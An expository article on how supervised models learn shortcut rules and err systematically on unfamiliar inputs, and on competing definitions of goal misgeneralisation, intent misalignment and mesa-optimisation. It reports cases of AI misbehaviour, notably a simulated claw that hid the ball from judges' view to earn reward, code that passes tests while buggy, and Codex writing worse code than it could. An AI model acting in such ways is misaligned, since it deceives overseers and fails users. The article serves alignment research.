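# Systematic errors of supervised models on unfamiliar inputs as a form of misalignment

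## How a model can fit its data and still learn the wrong rule

In supervised learning, a branch of machine learning, engineers give a program many examples of inputs paired with the outputs they want, and adjust the program until it reproduces those outputs. The resulting program, called a supervised model, can match every example and still have learned a different rule from the one the engineers intended. The difference has no effect while new inputs resemble the examples, but on unfamiliar inputs the model may keep its skills and still make the same kind of error repeatedly. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people intend, developed most of their vocabulary for agents, which are systems that choose actions in pursuit of a goal. It is still unclear how much of that vocabulary fits a model that only maps inputs to outputs.

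### Training, loss and unfamiliar inputs

Suppose the task is to tell whether a photograph contains a cow. Each training example is a pair: an input x (the photograph) and a label y ("cow" or "no cow"). The model is a function f with a large number of adjustable values, its parameters. A loss function ℓ assigns a penalty to each answer, small when the answer matches the label and large when it does not. Training changes the parameters step by step so as to lower the average penalty over all n examples:

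L(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The engineers want a model that detects cows, but their goal affects what it learns only through the photographs, the labels, the loss function and the model's design.

Engineers then test the model on photographs they held back. These usually come from the same collection as the training photographs, split at random, so both sets follow the same probability distribution. An out-of-distribution input comes from a different distribution than the training data. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives the condition as D_train(X,Y) ≠ D_test(X,Y) and distinguishes a special case, covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs X changes while the relation between an input and its correct label Y stays the same. A cow on a beach is a covariate shift for a detector trained only on pictures from farms, because the correct label is still "cow".

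### The cow detector

Now let every cow in the training set stand on grass, and let every picture without a cow show something other than a meadow: a street, a kitchen, an empty beach. The engineers want the answer "cow" whenever there is a cow, on any background. That mapping, including its values on inputs the training data lack, is the intended target. The rule "answer 'cow' whenever there is grass" gives the same answers on every training photograph and different answers elsewhere, which makes it an unintended target. Grass is here a shortcut: a feature that predicts the label in training but not in deployment. (Researchers also use the word for the rule that relies on such a feature.)

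Both rules have zero loss, and a test on held-back photographs from the same collection will not distinguish between them either. This is an example of underspecification, in which several models fit the data, as measured by the loss, but behave differently on new inputs. The data cannot determine which of these models training produces, so the result depends on inductive bias, which is whatever in the architecture, the initial parameter values and the training procedure favours one fitting model over another.

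In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these data: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. The network learned to go by position, whereas people go by shape. Changing only the architecture, to a convolutional network that applies the same filters all over the image, would have ruled out the position rule.

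The cow detector could respond to photographs of cows on sand in three ways. It may answer correctly. It may answer erratically, with "cow" for one picture and "no cow" for the next, in no discernible pattern. Or it may answer "no cow" every time because its output depends on the background, and the background is not grass. In that case, it should also answer "cow" for pictures of empty meadows.

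| Photograph | Model that learned "cow" | Model that learned "grass" | Model that breaks down on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | cow | cow | cow |
| Street, no cow | no cow | no cow | no cow |
| Cow on sand | cow | no cow | either, without pattern |
| Empty meadow | no cow | cow | either, without pattern |

On a test set of a hundred images of cows on sand and a hundred of empty meadows, a model that answers "cow" whenever it detects grass gets all two hundred wrong. Its errors are systematic, meaning that one stateable rule predicts them across many inputs. A model that breaks down on these images gets about half of them wrong, and its errors are scattered. That breakdown is a capability failure, in which a model no longer does anything competent on the new inputs. The grass model is still competent at detecting grass, and it would have a perfect score if its two outputs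 were renamed "grass" and "no grass".

A model that answers "no cow" to every cow on sand might have learned the grass rule, or it might answer "no" to anything unfamiliar. Only pictures of empty meadows can distinguish the two, because a model that learned the grass rule would answer "cow". Accuracy can also mislead. When Geirhos and colleagues changed the positions of the stars and moons, their network's accuracy fell to chance, but the network was still sorting pictures by position, which no longer had anything to do with the label. A model can therefore score at chance while following a rule perfectly, and the only way to find out is to sort its errors by the suspected feature.

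*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's error into bias, a steady tendency towards a wrong answer, and variance, the disagreement between repeated attempts at the same task. An ordinary image classifier gives the same answer each time it receives the same photograph, so it has no variance in this sense, even if its mistakes across different photographs look haphazard.

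### What real image classifiers do

The example of the cow on the beach comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, in which Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran photographs of cows through a commercial image tagger. For a cow on an alpine pasture, the top labels included "cow", "pasture" and "grass", each with confidence 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the top labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". These were all accurate, but none named an animal.

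Beery and colleagues measured how much new surroundings hurt a classifier, using photographs from camera traps, the motion-triggered cameras with which biologists monitor wildlife, at twenty locations in the American Southwest. Their classifier got 19.06% of images wrong at the locations it had trained on and 41.04% wrong at new locations, for the same set of species. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered these figures to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error rate still more than doubled at new locations. These error rates don't show whether the extra mistakes were systematic or scattered.

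*Noise or Signal* (2020) provides more direct evidence. It counts the ordinary photographs for which a model classifies the object correctly when the object is shown alone, but gives the same wrong class for the full picture and for the background alone. These are grass-detector errors, in which the background determines the answer. They made up about 3% of the model's predictions, so the pure form of the failure exists but is fairly rare on ordinary photographs.

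More recent evidence suggests that background reliance is a matter of degree. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, pasted cut-out objects onto backgrounds that matched them more or less well and tested 35 vision models. In every model, accuracy fell steadily as the mismatch grew, by roughly 9 to 19 percentage points from the best-matched pairs to the worst, although a minority of backgrounds had the opposite effect. When the object was removed, six representative models still named its class 13.3% of the time, out of a thousand possible classes. About a quarter of their wrong answers fell among the 25 classes most similar to the missing object, compared with 2.9% in a shuffled baseline for the full set of models. These classifiers rely mainly on the object but also use the background, and their errors are partly systematic.

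Bersch and colleagues also examined the internals of several vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches. In some of the misclassified pictures, many patches pointed to the right object but the final answer was still wrong. In the model they studied most closely, the correct class was among the top five candidates in 98.7% of these cases. So a model can answer wrongly even when it has the information to answer correctly. Most of the decline, however, came from pictures in which few patches pointed to the right object.

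### Words made for agents

Most alignment terms come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts in an environment and receives a reward, a number measuring how good the results are. Training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely.

Misalignment usually means that an AI system pursues goals other than the ones people intended, as in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that governments initiated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, describes misalignment more broadly as a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society, although a box on causes refers to a model that "acquires goals". The cow detector fits the broader description, but it may not fit the usual one because it is doubtful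 that the detector has a goal.

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a model receives correct feedback in training but competently pursues an unintended goal in a new setting. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first demonstrations. In one, a game-playing agent meant to collect a coin kept running to the end of the level after the coin had moved. Bengio and colleagues describe the problem more loosely, saying that a model may "draw incorrect general lessons from its training data".

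Misspecification is a fault in the labels, loss or reward, so that a model can satisfy them perfectly and still not do what anyone wanted. It can occur even when the model is not an agent. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, give the example of a self-driving system that learns by imitating human drivers. Many people roll slowly through stop signs where the law requires a full stop, and a system that imitated them perfectly would do the same.

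Reward hacking means scoring high on a reward or other measure without achieving what it was meant to measure. Ngo and colleagues recount an experiment in which human judges rewarded a simulated claw for grasping a ball. The system learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping and earned the reward.

The grass detector's error fits three categories, depending on whose definition one uses. The detector's labels were correct and its loss function was sensible, so the error looks like goal misgeneralisation, except that the detector is not an agent. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua use the same detector as an example of misalignment between a proxy and a true objective. They count the choice of data as part of the proxy, so on their view leaving out beaches was already a flaw in what the engineers specified. Bengio and colleagues define reward hacking as finding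 "unintended shortcuts" that earn a good score in training or evaluation without meeting the real aim. Read literally, this definition also covers the detector's reliance on grass.

### Why the label matters, and what is unsettled

This problem matters mainly because the training of language models starts with the same procedure as that of cow detectors. Developers first train language models to predict the next word of existing text, which researchers call self-supervised learning because the text supplies its own labels. They commonly follow this with supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers, and then with reinforcement learning. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua treat the first two stages mathematically as the minimisation of a loss over a data distribution. Bengio and colleagues point out that predicting the next word overlaps only in part with the real aim of giving accurate and helpful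 information. A language model therefore already tends to generalise in particular ways before reinforcement learning begins, and fine-tuning on narrow faulty examples can make it behave harmfully in general, an effect that researchers call emergent misalignment. Hägele and colleagues, however, hold that language models are not optimisers before reinforcement learning. On that view, prediction alone cannot produce misalignment if misalignment requires an optimiser.

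Langosco and colleagues see a resemblance between goal misgeneralisation and supervised models that use unreliable features, and call both "competent misgeneralization". But they add that capability and goal are hard to disentangle in supervised learning. An agent's understanding of its environment can be distinguished from the goal it pursues, whereas finding grass is both the grass detector's skill and its aim. The detector can therefore be described as either good at the wrong task or bad at the right one, and the choice of description affects the remedy. Ngo and colleagues observe that better planning would reduce an agent's capability failures but could make goal misgeneralisation worse. Similarly, training the detector to recognise grass better would make its errors more consistent.

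Langosco and colleagues' definition of this fault starts from an agent that earns low reward in the new setting, but supervised learning has no reward. The loss can replace the reward for a cow on sand, because everyone agrees on the label. However, people may disagree about the right output for a request unlike anything in a language model's training data. The essay *Outer vs inner misalignment* raises this difficulty for rewards, since there may be many reasonable ways to extend the original reward function under a large enough shift. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) proposes a definition that requires neither reinforcement learning nor an internal representation of a goal.

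This fault can look the same as reward hacking. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe a model that writes code which passes every supplied test but has a bug on an untested input. The model may have exploited a weakness in the tests, or it may only have failed to generalise beyond them, and the program looks the same either way. The two faults can need different repairs. The engineers could fix the grass detector's training set by adding cows on sand and empty meadows, without changing the loss function. With the claw, the same trick would still have earned reward however much footage they added from the same camera.

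## Definitions of misalignment that need no reward function

Langosco and colleagues defined goal misgeneralisation for agents that collect reward, so their definition doesn't cover the grass detector without adjustment. Shah and colleagues replaced the reward with any measure of performance. A 2021 paper on Codex, a model that writes computer code, had already defined misalignment by what the user would prefer. All three definitions can be adjusted to apply to a classifier, but whether the grass detector counts as misaligned sometimes depends on which one is used.

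### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues' definition has two conditions. The model must earn low reward in the new setting, and its behaviour there must look more like that of an agent with a goal than that of a device, meaning a mechanism that maps inputs to outputs. They use the second condition to make "competently pursues an unintended goal" precise.

The distinction comes from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). On their view, every physical system can be described as an agent or as a device, and the question is which description better predicts its behaviour for a given observer. Newtonian physics predicts the curve of a falling stone, which "it wants to reach the ground" leaves unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple. The Go program AlphaGo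 contains a network that picks moves without searching ahead, and "it wants to win at Go" is a much shorter description of that network than a list of its weights.

Langosco and colleagues turn this into two probabilities. Let τ be a trajectory, the record of what a system observed and did:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) · η_dev(d)

The first sum runs over candidate reward functions R. η_agt(R) is the plausibility of R before any observation, and p_agt(τ | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing R would produce the trajectory τ. A common choice is to make this probability proportional to exp(R(τ)), so trajectories with higher reward are more likely. The second sum runs over devices d in the same way. A policy (a rule for choosing actions) undergoes goal misgeneralisation if its test reward is low and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average over its trajectories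 in the test environment.

Langosco and colleagues checked the definition in a small grid maze, where any open square could be the goal. One policy kept walking to where the goal had been in training. Its negative log-probability was 14.1 under the agent description and 30 under the device description (lower means a better fit), so its probability of being an agent was 0.9999. Another policy had memorised a route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. It scored 72 as an agent and 69 as a device, so its probability of being an agent was 0.07. The definition therefore separates the two failures in a maze small enough to list every goal. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that in larger worlds it is hard to choose a useful prior over goals, and the computation soon becomes intractable.

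This definition uses reward twice. The "low test reward" is easy to replace with a high loss or error rate. The candidate rewards in the first sum are a bigger problem. Suppose one of them gives 1 for answering "cow" exactly when there is grass. An agent pursuing this reward and a device following the grass rule would answer every picture identically, so no set of pictures could favour one description over the other, and the result would depend entirely on the priors. In the maze, a single short goal explains many different moves from many starting points. A classifier makes one decision per picture, and its answer doesn't affect the next picture, so there is no sequence of moves for a goal to explain. The grass detector is as much a borderline case as the thermostat. The comparison has more evidence to use when a supervised model's outputs affect what happens next, as with a model that imitates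 recorded driving.

The result also depends on which goals the observer lists. Orseau and colleagues tested a simulated object that turned whenever it met a wall. It scored 20.09 as a device and 45.55 as an agent, where lower scores mean a better fit, so they classed it as a device, although they admit that "it wants to avoid walls" is a tempting description. But the only goals on their list were four coloured balloons, so the test could not have classed the object as an agent that wants to avoid walls.

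### A goal as any task the model performs well

Shah and colleagues give a definition that doesn't compare agents with devices. They start with the intended target, f*, and a family of functions f_θ that training can reach by changing the parameters θ. A scoring function s(f_θ, D) measures how well f_θ performs on a dataset D. For the cow detector, f* gives the correct label for every photograph and s is accuracy.

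They then define two more terms. A model is capable of a task in some setting if people can quickly tune it to do the task well there, relative to learning the task from scratch. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already performs the corresponding task well in that setting, with no tuning. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when three things hold in the test setting:

- the model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires;
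- its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal;
- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization doesn't require a reward, a sequence of actions or an environment. One of their examples is Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They showed it ten sample dialogues in which the computer asks the user for the values of two unknowns, then evaluates an arithmetic expression containing them. The model then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. When there were no unknowns, it still asked a question, such as "What's 6?", before answering. They describe the unintended goal as querying the user at least once before answering.

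The definition from Langosco and colleagues lacks the first condition, which matters for the grass detector. Two detectors could give identical answers to every photograph for different reasons. One might never have developed features for cows, because grass was enough to fit the training data. Teaching it to find cows on sand would be nearly as much work as starting from scratch, so by this definition it has a capability failure. The other might represent cows but give more weight to grass in its last layer. A few pictures of cows on sand might correct it, which makes its error goal misgeneralisation. Real classifiers probably have both problems, since Bersch and colleagues found strong internal evidence of the right object for only some of the misclassified pictures they examined.

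Shah and colleagues don't apply their own condition this strictly. Their examples of goal misgeneralisation include a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture, and they describe its capability as "image feature detection". That description is too general to show that the network could have quickly learned to tell the animals apart.

### A worked example: booking flights

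Shah and colleagues also give a small example in which an assistant learns to book flights for a user, Alice, from her past choices. For each flight, it computes a weighted sum of the cost, the number of stops and whether the flight is at night (1 or 0), then picks the flight with the highest sum. Alice's real preferences correspond to the weights [−1, −5, −3], so she dislikes cost, stops and night flights. The assistant happens to learn [1, −5, 2], which favours expensive flights and night flights. Shah and colleagues call the weights a learned reward, but the training is supervised and scores the assistant by the share of sets of flights from which it picks the same flight as Alice.

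The table gives the totals for one of the two training menus and for an invented test menu.

| Menu | Flight | Intended weights | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | cost 7, non-stop, night | −10 | 9 |
| Training | cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Training | cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| Test | cost 3, non-stop, day | −3 | 3 |
| Test | cost 9, non-stop, night | −12 | 11 |

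Both sets of weights pick the first flight on the training menu. On the test menu, the intended weights pick the cheap day flight, but the learned weights pick the expensive night flight.

In the other training menu, Alice took a non-stop night flight costing 8 over a one-stop night flight costing 5 and a one-stop day flight costing 7. Write c, s and n for the weights on cost, stops and night. Alice's choices on the two menus then require only that

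s ≤ 3c, s ≤ n − c and s ≤ n + c.

If s is −5, then any c of at least −5/3 fits the data, as long as n is at least |c| − 5. So we can't tell from the data whether Alice likes or dislikes paying more. She took the only non-stop flight both times, and an assistant that considered only the number of stops would have made the same choices.

To apply their definition, Shah and colleagues must decide what quick tuning means here, which they call "a thorny question". They assume that people can set the three weights directly. The assistant is then capable of choosing Alice's preferred flights, because someone could set the weights to [−1, −5, −3], but not of choosing the flight with the fewest daytime legs, because no feature records that. On the test menu, its behaviour is inconsistent with the intended goal and consistent with the goal given by [1, −5, 2], so this is goal misgeneralisation.

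However, the test menu doesn't show which unintended goal the assistant has. An assistant that cared only about high prices and one that cared only about flying at night would both pick the night flight costing 9. A choice between a non-stop day flight costing 9 and a non-stop night flight costing 3 would distinguish those two goals. The learned weights give these flights totals of 9 and 5, so the assistant would take the expensive day flight. Many other weights would still fit these choices, and Shah and colleagues accept that several goals can be consistent with the same behaviour.

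### Codex and what the user would prefer

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced Codex, a language model that OpenAI trained on public code, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They argued that such a model is better described as "trying" to continue its prompt in the same style than as trying to help. If so, we would expect it to follow confused code with more confused code, even when it could write better code.

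Their definition gives sufficient conditions for what they call intent misalignment. A model is misaligned if it outputs B when the user would prefer A, and it can both output A and distinguish situations where the user wants A from those where the user wants B. Evidence of capability can come from rewording the prompt, fine-tuning on much less data than the original training used, or editing the model's internals. Good performance on another task that requires the same ability can also serve as indirect evidence. Shah and colleagues based their notion of capability on this one.

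The experiment used HumanEval, a set of short Python problems with automatic tests. Chen and colleagues took 30 of the problems and wrote a subtly buggy solution to each, with errors such as a loop that ran one step too far or a single mistyped character. They then tested Codex models of several sizes on 158 problems. Each prompt began with three correctly solved examples, three examples with subtly buggy solutions, or no examples. In some prompts they added a comment telling the model to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs.

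The models wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. The added comment helped a little but did not close the gap. Chen and colleagues concluded that Codex was misaligned because they judged that it could write code with fewer bugs and could tell when the user did not want bugs. Based on the growing gap, they also warned that the problem would probably persist or get worse in larger models.

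The evidence is stronger for the first capability condition than for the second. The models wrote better code after good examples, which shows that they were able to, but not that they could do so after bad examples. For the second condition, Chen and colleagues assumed that a little fine-tuning would teach the model to recognise the instruction to write correct code. This assumption is plausible, but they did not test it.

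They also considered whether the model did worse on the buggy prompts merely because they were unfamiliar, but thought this unlikely to matter much, since the training data contained plenty of poor code with similar bugs. If they are right, this was not a failure on out-of-distribution inputs. The error looks more like misspecification, because the training objective favoured code that resembled its surroundings. The definition doesn't mention training, so it covers both misspecification and misgeneralisation.

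Later work on buggy code found larger effects, but it is less clear that they show misalignment. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) tested four small code models on partial programs that contained a potential bug. On HumanEval problems, the share they solved at the first attempt fell from 41.1–54.9% with clean partial code to 0.5–3.1% with buggy partial code. They solved 3.9–9.3% with no partial code, so they did worse with a buggy start than with none. But these models had to work around a bug in the program they were completing. The paper suggests that they sometimes failed to react to the bug, and sometimes reacted but could not find a way around it, probably because such repairs are rare in good code. Failing to react would fit intent misalignment if the models could have done better, but failing to find a way around the bug is a lack of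 skill.

*LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) comes closer to showing what kind of error a model makes, because it compares completions with both a known buggy line and its corrected version. For "if" statements, GPT-3.5 produced 33 correct completions and 23 buggy ones. For another type of statement, the small model Gemma-7b produced 16 correct completions, 15 buggy ones and 64 that did not comply with the task. Those 64 look more like a capability failure. The figures illustrate how to tell the errors apart, but they don't show how often today's models make them, because all of these models are old and weak by current standards.

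For a cow detector, the two capability conditions are nearly equivalent. When the picture shows a cow on sand, A is "cow" and B is "no cow". To tell when the user wants "cow", the model has to tell whether there is a cow in the picture, which is the original task. This definition therefore gives the same result as Shah and colleagues' definition. A detector that represents cows but relies on grass is misaligned, and one without any features for cows is merely incompetent.

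### Every function is competent at computing itself

Shah and colleagues' third condition, that the behaviour be consistent with some other goal, is easy to satisfy. A classifier that breaks down on new photographs and gives answers in no discernible pattern still performs perfectly if its task is defined as giving exactly those answers. The same is true of any function, so an observer can always find an unintended goal afterwards, and the condition can't be used to distinguish misalignment from breakdown.

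Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) prove in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that any policy in any environment is optimal under some reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) construct a simple one in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, which gives a reward of 1 whenever the action is the one the policy would take and 0 otherwise.

R_π(s, a) = 1 if π(s) = a, and 0 otherwise

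Here s is the situation and a is the action. For an image classifier, s is the photograph and a is the label. Shah and colleagues partly guard against this by choosing examples in which the model does nearly as well as possible on some "non-trivial task", but they don't define "non-trivial".

An obvious remedy is to state the rule before looking at the errors and then test it on new inputs. If a model's answers to twenty new photographs were coin flips, a rule stated in advance would match them all about once in a million tries. Langosco and colleagues ran a check of this kind on their coin-collecting agent, which might have learned either to move right or to go to the wall at the end of the level. They built levels in which the agent could pass through the wall, and it kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

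MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, offer a way to put a number on such a test. Their measure starts with a stated utility function U, which gives a value to each outcome, and scores how much better U predicts behaviour than chance does:

MEG_U(π) = max E_π [log π_U(D | inputs) − log(1/k)]

D is the decision and k is the number of options. The maximum is taken over policies π_U that reach some level of utility and are otherwise as random as possible, so an imperfect agent can still count as pursuing U. For example, suppose a mouse sees cheese to its left or right. If it goes to the cheese 80% of the time, it scores 0.19 for the goal of getting cheese. If it always does, it scores 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), the highest possible score for a choice between two options. The measure applies to single decisions, including classification.

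The grass detector's scores on this measure also depend on the choice of test pictures. On a test set containing only cows on sand and empty meadows, the detector always follows the grass rule and scores 0.69 for it. It also scores 0.69 for the correct label, even though its answers are always wrong, because the measure gives consistently avoiding a goal the same score as consistently pursuing it. (MacDermott and colleagues point this out and suggest a minus sign for such cases.) Adding equal numbers of cows on grass and streets without cows removes the ambiguity. The detector is then right half the time, so its score for the correct label drops to 0, while its score for the grass rule stays at 0.69.

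Besides predicting the model's answers in advance, the rule must be much shorter than the model. Otherwise an exact copy of the model would qualify, because it gives the same answer as the model on every new photograph, including those on which the model breaks down. The rule "It answers 'cow' when there is grass" takes one line, whereas a copy of the network takes millions of numbers.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that this requirement needs care. They studied how to infer preferences from the behaviour of people who are not fully rational. An observer then has to guess both a reward function and a planner, the procedure that turns the reward into actions. They argue that in any reasonable programming language the simplest pairs that fit the behaviour include empty ones, such as R_π with a planner that takes the action with the highest reward, so simplicity is not enough to identify the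 true pair. Any pair that reproduces the behaviour exactly has to contain all the information in that behaviour, and R_π adds almost nothing to it. The difficulty is much smaller if the rule may be approximate. The grass rule only has to predict most of the network's errors on a stated kind of input, in far fewer words than a list of those errors would take.

The length of a rule also depends on the language used to state it. "Grass" is short in English because English has a word for it, but a network may rely on a texture or a faint pattern that people have no name for. Its errors could then be systematic and still look scattered to people who examine them, so failing to find a short rule is weak evidence that there is none. Langosco and colleagues raise a similar doubt about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail, and ask whether these are "bugs or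 features".

One kind of breakdown passes all these tests. A detector that answers "no cow" to every unfamiliar picture follows a very short rule that anyone could state beforehand and that would predict every new error. But its answer no longer depends on the picture. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that got stuck near the top of its map when they turned its view upside down. They count this as a capability failure, even though "stay near the top" would describe it well. Requiring the model to retain some capability excludes such cases. Its answers must still vary with the input in a way that takes some skill, and under Shah and colleagues' stricter condition it must also be capable of the intended task.

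### How much tuning, and how bad a result

The condition of retained capability is only as clear as the phrase "quickly tuned". Chen and colleagues compare the tuning data with the original training data, and Shah and colleagues compare tuning with learning from scratch. Both comparisons make the condition easier to meet as models grow. A large language model is trained on so much text that a million new examples would be a small addition, even though that many can teach it a new skill. A network that already recognises a thousand kinds of object may learn almost any visual distinction from a few hundred pictures. Nearly every mistake such a model makes would then satisfy the capability condition.

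A fairer test would fix the amount of tuning in advance and give the same tuning to a comparison model. If fifty pictures of cows on sand and fifty of empty meadows corrected the grass detector but taught an untrained network of the same design nothing useful, that would show that the detector started with something relevant. This might not be a representation of cows, because general skills such as finding edges and outlines would help too. A better comparison would be a network trained on pictures of similar places without cows. The tuned detector would also need testing on new backgrounds, such as snow, since it might only have learned a rule about sand.

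The phrase "low reward" is also vague. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that Langosco and colleagues never define it, and that Shah and colleagues don't specify a reference value for bad performance, although they show a random policy for comparison in two examples. Most theoretical work measures performance against the best possible result, but a model can fall short of that and still be useful. The worst possible result is not a much better reference, because it describes a system that sets out to do harm.

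Marklund and colleagues use two other reference points. The baseline value V∅ is what happens if nobody deploys the system. The orthogonal value V⊥ is the value of a course of events that is very simple to describe and has no connection to what people want. For a number η between 0 and 1, performance V is η-catastrophic if

V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅.

At η = 0, any result at or below the baseline counts as catastrophic. At η = 1, the system has destroyed all the value that the baseline had over an unrelated world. In the grid-world example, the baseline is about 7.8 and the value of the unrelated world (the orthogonal value) is 0, so a result of 3.9 is catastrophic to degree η = 0.5.

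Marklund and colleagues' definition is meant for agents that act over time, but it carries over roughly to a classifier, although "catastrophic" is too strong a word for mislabelled photographs. Suppose that biologists who sort photographs by hand get 90% right, and that labels with no connection to the photographs would be right 50% of the time. A detector that gets 80% right at new locations is well above chance, but replacing the biologists with it makes the results worse. On Marklund and colleagues' scale, it is a quarter of the way from the baseline (90%) to the orthogonal value (50%). If nobody would otherwise have sorted the photographs, the same detector might be a clear gain. The same accuracy can therefore be good or bad depending on what the model replaces.

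The result also depends on the mix of inputs. If cows on sand and empty meadows make up 3% of the pictures the grass detector is used on, and it gets the rest right, it is 97% accurate and better than the biologists. A test set of exceptions is the right tool for finding out which rule a model follows, but it greatly overstates the harm. The relevant measure of harm is the average error over the inputs the model will receive in use, with extra weight on serious mistakes.

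### A checklist for judging one failure

1. Write down the correct output for the inputs in question, and check that people agree on it. If the labels or the loss function favoured the error, it is misspecification, whatever else is true of it.
2. State the suspected rule in a sentence before looking at any new outputs, along with at least one rival rule that would explain the errors already seen.
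3. Collect new inputs on which these rules disagree with the intended target and with each other. Include errors in both directions, such as cows without grass and grass without cows, and some ordinary inputs.
4. Count how many of the model's answers each rule predicts, and compare the counts with chance and with a constant answer. If no rule does well, treat the failure as a breakdown for now, but remember that the right rule may have no simple name.
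5. Tune the model on a small number of examples fixed in advance, give a comparison model the same examples, and test both on further new inputs. If the model improves no faster than the comparison, it probably lacked the ability, and only the looser definitions would count its error as misalignment.
6. Estimate performance on the mix of inputs expected in use, and compare it with what would happen without the model.

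## Whether a model without goals can be misaligned

These checks can show that a detector follows the wrong rule consistently and could easily have learned the right one. Some researchers would still not call it misaligned, because they think a system must have goals to be misaligned. The dispute is partly about words, but it also affects what people look for inside a model and how they try to repair it.

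### Applying rules and searching

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A training procedure is an optimiser because it searches for parameter values with a low loss, but the image classifier it produces generally isn't one. The paper makes the same point about a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle because a person searched for a design that would, although the cap itself doesn't search for anything. On this view, the cow detector can have a purpose without having a goal.

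Training can also produce a model that runs its own search, which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimiser. The objective of that search, the mesa-objective, may agree with the training objective on the training data but differ from it elsewhere. They imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it might navigate skilfully to the red objects. They call the gap between the mesa-objective and the training objective the inner alignment problem. The outer alignment problem is the gap between the training objective and what the programmers want. A grass detector has no mesa-objective, so it can't have an inner alignment problem, even though its reliance on grass causes errors much as the maze agent's reliance on red does.

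Applying a rule and searching are hard to distinguish exactly. One could describe a two-label classifier as searching a picture for a region that matches a stored shape, and a route-finding program as applying a rule that returns the shortest path to a red door. A clearer difference is the range of outputs. The classifier can only give one of its two labels, whereas a system that writes plans or text has a huge number of possible outputs, some of them harmful.

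Supervised training can also produce something very like a search. In an experiment without any reward, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained transformers to predict the next element of number sequences from simulated dynamical systems. To predict well, a model had to work out the rule behind each sequence from the part it had already seen. They found evidence that the early layers combined neighbouring elements, and that later layers used these combinations to fit a small linear model Φ by gradient descent, reducing its error on the sequence so far:

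L_t(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖s_{t′+1} − Φ s_{t′}‖²

Here s_{t′} is the element at an earlier step t′, and the sum runs over the steps before t. Nobody had built this procedure into the network. The result is evidence against a blanket claim that models trained only to predict are not optimisers, as Hägele and colleagues say of language models before reinforcement learning. But the tasks were synthetic, and fitting a sequence of numbers is very different from having a goal about the outside world.

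### Goals as descriptions of behaviour

The usual reply to the objection about search is that "goal" need only describe behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the mesa-objective from the behavioural objective, which is whatever a system's behaviour appears to optimise. They say it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for coherent objectives. Langosco and colleagues use "goal" in the behavioural sense and state that goal misgeneralisation can occur without mesa-optimisation. They also state that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimisation.

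The earlier essay *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* gives an example that closely matches one of those experiments. It describes a simple network that always moves towards the nearest key, because keys lead to rewards, and concludes that the network is "just applying a heuristic". Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where it earned a reward only for opening chests and each chest used up a key. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Describing the agent as collecting keys predicts this behaviour well, whether or not the network searches internally.

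*Malign generalization without internal search* gives an example that certainly involves no search. A simulated spacecraft learns to land on a pad that is always red in training. Its program has three rules. If the red ground is to the left, it sets the left thruster to 45% and the right to 50%. If the red ground is to the right, it swaps these settings. If the red ground is directly below, it sets both to 35%. When there is a red crater and a blue pad, the craft steers competently to the crater.

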